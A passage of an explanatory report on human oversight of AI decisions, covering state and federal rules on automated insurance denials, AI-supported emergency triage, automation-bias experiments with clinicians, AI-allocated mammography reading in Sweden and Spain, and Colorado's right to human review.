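| Medicare Advantage rules | January 2024 | A physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it |
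| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or competent health professional may find care medically unnecessary; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary |
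| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each such denial, using independent medical judgment |

California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the members are using that law against Cigna. SB 1120 also requires that person to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. A doctor who signs off on 50 denials in ten seconds can't have considered any of these. SB 1120 covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer wouldn't escape it by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI.

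Nebraska's wording is much easier to satisfy on paper. If a doctor confirms every denial that the software recommends, the insurer can say that AI was not the *sole* basis for any of them. Arizona requires individual review, which rules out signing off on denials in batches. Texas may have gone furthest, because the word "partly" in its law could cover software that only flags a claim for denial, even if a doctor then reads the whole file. In 2025, Maryland passed a law similar to California's.

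State laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, which is how most Americans with insurance through a large employer are covered. They also don't usually apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal rules take priority.

The federal rules address a practice close to the alleged use of nH Predict. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance telling insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. The patient who needs 35 days should keep her coverage on day 20 if an honest reassessment shows that she still can't manage at home. None of these rules sets a minimum time per claim or a minimum catch rate.

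### WISeR and the contractors' share of savings

In January 2026 Medicare began its own pilot of AI review, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which seldom requires approval before treatment. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Doctors who don't request approval in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. The pilot excludes emergency care and is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

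The contractors use AI to assess requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than many banks offer loan applicants, because the clinician has relevant training and acts before the refusal takes effect.

The difficulty is that Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality such as the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose the share is 10 percent and an implant costs $20,000. The contractor then earns $2,000 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. A clinician who catches 60 mistaken AI recommendations to refuse implants costs her employer $120,000 in lost payments. She might catch them anyway, out of professional duty or fear for her licence, but the contractor has little financial reason to give her more time to look for errors.

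Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar incentive, because they receive a fixed monthly payment for each member and keep what they don't spend on care. A WISeR contractor keeps only part of the savings, but unlike an insurer, it has no members who might leave for a competitor after a bad experience.

CMS's quality adjustment could offset the incentive if it cut payments enough for wrong refusals. In the example, a contractor would have to lose more than $2,000 per wrong refusal before it made financial sense to catch them. CMS would also have to find those refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which should expose some errors. But if a doctor gives up and the patient goes without the implant, the accounts will not show that the refusal was wrong unless someone audits it.

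## Emergency triage: do nurses and doctors catch the AI's mistakes?

An emergency department treats patients at every priority level, so it usually finds out later who was seriously ill, whereas a bank that refuses a loan usually can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Triage is therefore one of the few high-impact decisions where a reviewer's mistakes can be counted.

Over 70 percent of US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for people who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for people at high risk who should not wait. Everyone else is sorted by how many kinds of test or treatment the triage nurse expects them to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

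Under-triage means rating a patient's urgency too low, and over-triage means rating it too high. An under-triaged patient may get worse in the waiting room. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, who wait longer while someone gets a bed or a scan sooner than necessary. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that mistakes are especially troublesome in the middle levels, where most patients are and a small change in rating can greatly change the wait.

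*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care patients later needed. Triage staff, relying on vital signs and judgement, under-triaged 3.3 percent of patients and over-triaged 28.9 percent. They recognised only 66 percent of the critically ill. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because the researchers knew how each visit ended and the nurse did not. A fair evaluation of an AI tool would still compare it with staff who miss about a third of the sickest patients.

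### One patient at an AI-supported triage desk

Suppose the woman with nausea and an aching jaw, who is having a heart attack, goes to a hospital that uses TriageGO, a machine-learning tool that predicts how ill a patient will turn out to be. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works in three emergency departments of one US health system.

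The tool uses the woman's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival. It estimates three probabilities: that she will need intensive care or die in hospital, that she will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit her. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission.

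Suppose a woman's vital signs are almost normal and the nurse has typed "nausea" as the complaint. Within seconds the tool recommends level 4, with an explanation that the woman's normal pulse and oxygen level reduced her estimated risk. The nurse can accept this or choose another level. She has heard that the woman's jaw aches and can see that she is sweating. If the nurse suspects a heart attack, she chooses level 2 and the woman gets an electrocardiogram. If the explanation reassures the nurse, she accepts level 4 and the woman joins the queue for minor cases.

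Either way, the explanation correctly describes how the tool reached level 4 from its inputs, but it doesn't alert the nurse to the missing fact.

A hospital that records both the AI's recommended triage level and the nurse's choice can later compare them with what happened to the patient. From this it can estimate how often nurses correct the AI's mistakes (the catch rate) and how often they overrule it when it was right (the false reversal rate).

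### What changed when hospitals installed the software

Levin and colleagues analysed 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each of the three departments introduced the tool, between 2021 and 2023. The share of patients rated level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The remaining share, at the two most urgent levels, fell from about 27 to 25 percent. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

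Several of the researchers work for the tool's maker, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effect from other changes during those years. But such a large shift suggests that nurses often followed advice to rate patients lower. The analysis covers patient flow and money, so it doesn't settle whether they were right to follow that advice.

The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits, which raised the hospitals' operating margin by $12.6 million under one accounting method and $0.9 million under another. Because the money comes from treating people faster, a hospital has some reason to dislike nurses who keep raising the tool's ratings. According to TechTarget, one health system that bought a rival tool, KATE AI, worked with the nurses' union to reassure staff that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool.

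Nurses' judgment can add little to a model's accuracy, even when nobody discourages them from giving it. In a study at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, triage nurses and a machine learning model each predicted which patients the hospital would admit. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent. The model also identified 70.8 percent of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8 percent for the nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

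This slightly weakens the idea that the human reviewer contributes facts the software lacks. However, the researchers combined the two sets of predictions themselves, whereas a reviewing nurse can choose when to disagree. She may have something decisive to add about only a few patients, such as the woman with the aching jaw, and an average over 46,912 visits would hardly show it.

There is little evidence on how AI triage affects patients' health. A 2025 systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients.

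### Language models compared with triage staff

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, had general-purpose language models assign triage levels using the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. They compared the answers from GPT-5 (in its Thinking and Instant modes), Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 with the levels that emergency physicians had assigned. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, DeepSeek and Gemini scored about 0.47 and GPT-5 Instant scored 0.18. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. Because the physicians' ratings were the standard, disagreeing with a physician's mistake lowered a model's score.

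*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found the opposite error among the sickest patients. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five models tested, put 78 percent of true level 1 patients at level 2. Nearly 17 percent of the cases in this test were level 1, compared with 0.6 percent in the Californian hospitals, so the sample was much sicker than the patients in an ordinary waiting room.

The researchers also asked again with only the patient's gender changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a different triage level in 12 percent of cases, and the differences disadvantaged women about twice as often as men. Nemotron-3-Super gave a different level in 43.8 percent. A nurse has almost no chance of catching this bias, since she sees only the answer for the patient in front of her. The hospital would have to test for it across many patients.

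Ranking patients may be easier than assigning them urgency levels. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of children's clinical notes and asked which child was more urgent. It was right 73 percent of the time, and its mistakes were more common when the two children were similar in urgency, where the order matters less.

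Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the tests are a better guide to the kinds of errors reviewers should expect than to how often they will see them.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in AI output to measure how many of them reviewers catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

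Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. The first group's top choice was the correct diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. These averages include the three cases where both groups had correct advice. If the second group also got 90.5 percent of those right, its success rate on the three cases with wrong advice was about 62 percent. That is much better than blind acceptance, but physicians would still miss more than a third of the errors.

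The training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from the AI's mistakes. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how many of the altered cases the physicians would have solved on their own.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

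| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the tool's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that observed its staff only in those cases could not tell which of them would cope when the tool was wrong.

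Explaining the AI's advice does not always help clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The form of the explanation may matter. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong advice when it gave a list of possible diagnoses.

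Citations can be harmful when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians resisted 92 percent of the model's incorrect recommendations when it gave no supporting citation, but only 35 percent when it gave one. Citations also made them much more willing to accept correct advice, so removing them would have a drawback. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so part of the pattern may arise because those already inclined to agree judged the sources generously.

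In one study, physicians did better with AI recommendations when they were also shown information about how reliable the AI was. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

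In this design a machine does much of the error-spotting, and the physician decides whether to act on it. Testing the design with planted errors may make it look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a model makes a mistake on its own, perhaps because a case is misleading, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light.

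### Why diagnosis results may not carry over to triage

None of these experiments tested nurses at a triage desk, and the differences could matter in both directions.

The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to take in the complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Consulting an AI can also take time. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but more slowly. A nurse with a full waiting room may therefore accept more wrong advice than the physicians in Pakistan did.

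On the other hand, a triage nurse can see the patient and ask questions. Physicians working from written cases had only the facts the model had used, much like the bankers who chose between loan applicants. The nurse also needs to know only how soon someone must be seen. If the software mistakes a stroke for dangerously low blood sugar, its urgency rating is still about right. And because a triage level is provisional, a second look an hour later may correct a mistake that everyone missed on arrival.

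Planted errors are also far more frequent than real ones. Half of the altered set in Pakistan was wrong, as were 30 percent of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which simulated urgent decisions about trauma patients, made 3 of 12 recommendations wrong and confined the errors to borderline cases to make them more realistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) measured errors that an AI made naturally. The AI was wrong in 120 (2.3 percent) of the 5,264 readings in which it assisted pathologists. Only 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

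That is one in ten of the AI's mistakes, which sounds much less alarming than the radiologists' results. But the pathologists did not catch all of the other 108, which include mistakes they would have made without the AI. Pathologists also don't have a queue of people in pain in front of them, as triage nurses do. How often a triage nurse catches a good tool's mistakes is unknown, and hospitals that already store both ratings are in the best position to find out.

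### Chatbots that advise patients directly

When someone asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, no nurse sees the answer first. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and gender. In the most quoted result, the tool under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies by advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

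That figure rests on 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no errors in 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Much more often, it was too cautious, sending people to a doctor in 65 percent of answers about conditions they could safely have monitored at home.

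Measured under-triage also depends on how the model is asked to answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer or larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same cases. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the under-triage rate was 17 percent with the original exam-style prompt. With the cases rewritten in a patient's own words, the rate was 21 percent when the model had to reply with one letter and 50 percent when it could answer freely. All the free answers that were counted as failures advised seeing a doctor within two days, and many advised being seen that day and going to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A physician who checked a sample thought most of this advice was safe.

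Conditional advice is reasonable if the patient has a glucose meter and reads to the end. At a triage desk, the nurse would take the reading. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own. Accuracy dropped dramatically when members of the public described the symptoms, because they left things out or misunderstood the reply. A clinician who only read the chatbot's draft before it went out could fix a badly worded reply, but wouldn't know what the patient had left out either.

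*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5 percent. Of all the chatbots' errors, 97 percent were over-triage. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so a clinic that reviewed only low-confidence answers would not catch any of them.

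### When waiting for a reviewer does harm

Suppose 1,000 people message a health service's chatbot and 50 of them have an emergency. At the 5.5 percent error rate, the chatbot correctly tells about 47 of them to get help immediately and tells three to wait. If a clinician must approve every message and the queue takes half an hour, 47 people with emergencies each lose half an hour so that the clinician has a chance to catch three errors. The service could instead send "go now" messages immediately and hold only the less urgent ones for review. The clinician would still see all three errors, and the 47 would lose no time, but nobody would stop the unnecessary trips to hospital.

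Anthropic's policy requires review before personal medical advice and before setting triage priority, and it does not distinguish between raising and lowering urgency. One argument against such a distinction is that moving a patient up in a waiting room moves other people down. But the harm from moving a patient up is spread across many people rather than falling on one. Suppose the department calls one patient every six minutes, and a nurse moves a woman with a heart attack from thirty-first place to first. She waits three hours less and thirty other people each wait six minutes more, so the total waiting time is unchanged.

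If the software wrongly moves a patient with a stomach bug ahead of thirty others, each of them waits six minutes longer. If it wrongly moves her from first place to thirty-first, she alone waits three more hours, which could be dangerous. A sensible rule would let a higher rating take effect at once and have a nurse check it afterwards, but require the nurse's approval before anyone moves down.

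This would focus the nurse's attention on patients rated less urgent than before, where TriageGO seems to have had its largest effect. It would also give up some of the time the hospitals saved. Small delays add up if the software is too cautious. Ten patients wrongly moved ahead delay the next person in line by an hour, and if that person has sepsis, over-triage does the same damage as under-triage.

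The nurse could also rate each patient before seeing the software's level, and the department could then use the more urgent of the two. Staff in the Californian hospitals missed 34 of every 100 critically ill patients. If the nurse missed that many and the software missed 30, both would miss only about 10 of the same patients, assuming their errors were unrelated. The real number would be higher because both rely on the same vital signs. Over-triage would also rise, in departments that already rate more than a quarter of their patients too high.

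## Breast screening in Sweden: fewer human readings, more cancers found

Besides recommending decisions, AI can determine how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to choose which mammograms needed two readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found more cancers this way with 44 percent fewer readings.

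### How the trial divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read the 7.2 percent that scored 10. In both groups, readers could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

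Radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to read the images before switching the marks on.

The researchers showed radiologists the score early to influence their readings. They call this a "beneficial bias" because radiologists should overlook less when they know that cancer is likely and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is unlikely.

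### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures on detection and workload.

| | With AI, one or two radiologists | Without AI, two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
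| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Their rate is the main check on whether having fewer readers meant that dangerous cancers were missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial didn't establish a reduction. It did rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance.

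The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening round would probably have found many of the other 65 anyway. Some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure how often this happened or how many women died of breast cancer.

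### A radiologist still read every image

About 49,000 women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, but none had a result from software alone. The trial therefore supports allocating review by risk, but it didn't test removing review and can't show how much the radiologists added to the software.

The radiologists did not simply follow the software. It flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the researchers had told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of them, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls from 1,110 to about 1,510. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists, although the recall figures don't show whether any of those 400 women had cancer.

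A Spanish trial came closer to testing the removal of human review. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the software classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, this strategy left about two-thirds of the mammograms unread. Two radiologists also read all 31,301 women's mammograms in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two strategies without any woman missing a human reading.

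For every 10,000 women, the AI strategy found about ten more cancers and recalled about 70 more women, a rise in recalls too large to meet the trial's standard. These totals don't isolate the effect of leaving low-risk mammograms unread. Leaving them unread can only miss cancers, so the gain must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support.

If Anthropic's review clause applied to such software, it would allow the Swedish arrangement, because a radiologist interprets every mammogram before the woman gets her result. It would probably forbid the Spanish arrangement. The Spanish researchers call for more work on the legal side of leaving mammograms unread.

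Other evidence suggests that the software alone is quite good at finding cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

### When the software is wrong

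*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave a much less encouraging picture of radiologists working with AI. In the experiment, described above, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

MASAI is compatible with this finding because the 2023 experiment measured something else. The researchers made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a tool in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the answers. Readers also saw a suggested category for the whole mammogram, which is harder to check than a mark on one spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

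According to the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have since tested a related idea, using heatmaps to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice, which researchers had altered in 30 percent of cases. When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before deciding, they followed it 36.1 percent of the time. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice 33.9 percent of the time. Heatmaps lowered these rates to 17.8 and 17.2 percent.

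The researchers recommend that radiologists first read the images without AI, but their figures suggest this helps very little by itself. The heatmap result looks stronger, though the radiologists used heatmaps in the last of three rounds on the same images, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

AI may be more dangerous when it fails to mark a cancer than when it marks healthy tissue. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the software had missed. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. When the software wrongly marked healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these women with AI, compared with 21 percent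 without it.

The researchers conclude that developers should set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. Doing both may be hard because software that flags weaker signs of cancer usually produces more marks.

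A low risk score could have a similar effect to a missing mark. A radiologist who reads alone and sees a score of 2 may look less carefully. MASAI's interval cancer results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but they can't exclude a small one. Nearly all of its 16 radiologists were also experienced, and experience sometimes protects readers from being swayed by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced ones rated a scan as unremarkable.

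### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but they might still have done worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

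People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. Creative tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

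| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 bird pictures, the AI alone got 27 wrong, while people and the AI together got only 10 wrong. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or 63 percent. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected.

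The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly involve older systems. Newer models haven't clearly changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same group, again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. Across the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

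Results vary widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which physicians scored 74 percent on difficult cases without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

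By contrast, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored about 10 percent higher than either the people or the model alone, whichever did better. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone and improved even on questions the AI could not solve. GPT-4o is now an old model, so people may have less to add to its successors.

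### What a reviewer needs in order to add accuracy

Suppose an AI gets 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer working alone gets 80 percent right, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions they disagree 260 times, and the AI is right in 180 of those cases and the reviewer in 80. If she always overrules the AI when they disagree, the number of errors doubles from 100 to 200, and if she always defers to it, the number stays at 100.

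A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if she knows which disagreements to pursue. If she overrules the AI in 50 cases and is right in 40, the errors fall from 100 to 70. A reviewer who is more accurate than the AI is right in most disagreements anyway, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found gains in that situation.

Being selective can't help a reviewer who is never right when the AI is wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested physicians on 40 cases. Most of the senior physicians diagnosed 23 correctly without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 right, including all 23 of theirs, so none of their own correct answers could fix its mistakes. With the model's help they got 33 right, three fewer than the model alone. However, working through the model's answer also led them to solve one case that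 both they and the model had previously got wrong.

A reviewer is more likely to catch the AI's mistakes if she has information it lacks or tends to make different kinds of mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed either alone because their errors differed. But these groups combine separate judgments, and a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake.

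She also has to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants whether the answers had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI. They did clearly worse when participants got explanations without feedback. This compares different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

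Radiologists get this kind of feedback, because further tests show whether a woman they recalled has cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have helped MASAI's radiologists improve during the trial. A loan officer who agrees with a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

Checking the AI's output also has to be easier than redoing the whole task. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may explain why AI helps with mammograms more than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning herself.

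Reviewers may lose the skill they need if they rely on AI for too long. The same review describes four Polish centres where doctors routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent during the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent during the three months after. Other changes over those months may have contributed to the drop.

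### Allocating review by risk elsewhere

A bank could adopt MASAI's approach most directly if two loan officers already read every file. For 1,000 files at ten minutes each, that takes 333 hours. If one officer read every file and a second read only the riskiest 7.2 percent, it would take 179 hours. But banks usually have at most one reviewer per file. If that reviewer skips the low-risk files, nobody reads them, as in the Spanish design.

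The bank would also need a different kind of score. Transpara ranks women by how likely they are to have cancer, so a second reader can check the mammograms where an oversight would do most harm. A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to default, so the plumber's refusal may look like an easy case, just as it might be a clear red in the German traffic-light system. To protect him, the bank would have to rank refusals by how likely they are to be wrong. It can't measure that directly, but it could send every file with a sudden gap in income to an officer who reads the correspondence.

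Any such ranking needs regular checking. MASAI's researchers had configured the software to give about a tenth of mammograms the top score, but only 7.2 percent received it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when NHS sites tried out Google's mammography AI, its developers found that the images differed enough from earlier ones to require new thresholds. If nobody had noticed, the software would have kept sorting women by outdated thresholds.

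## Colorado and California: review after the decision, on request

Sweden's breast screening trial used a risk score to decide which mammograms a second person would read. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will largely let the affected person decide whether a human reviews a decision. If a company uses software to help refuse someone a loan or a job, that person can ask for a human to look again. California's new rules start on the same day and can also lead to a human appeal, but they don't apply if a person was properly involved in the original decision.

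Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). It replaced a 2024 AI Act that was due to take effect that June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the older law imposed duties of care and risk assessments, whereas the new one mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them respond.

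### Which decisions Colorado covers

The Act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies to refusals and to worse terms that would probably limit someone's access to the service. Offering the plumber $9,000 when the van costs $15,000 would probably qualify.

Exemptions remove much of health care and insurance from this list. Colorado hospitals covered by federal health privacy law usually need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in decisions about employment or financial assistance. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant with the Act for their insurance business. The woman with the misjudged heart attack therefore has no right to review under the Act, although a review weeks later would do little to help her.

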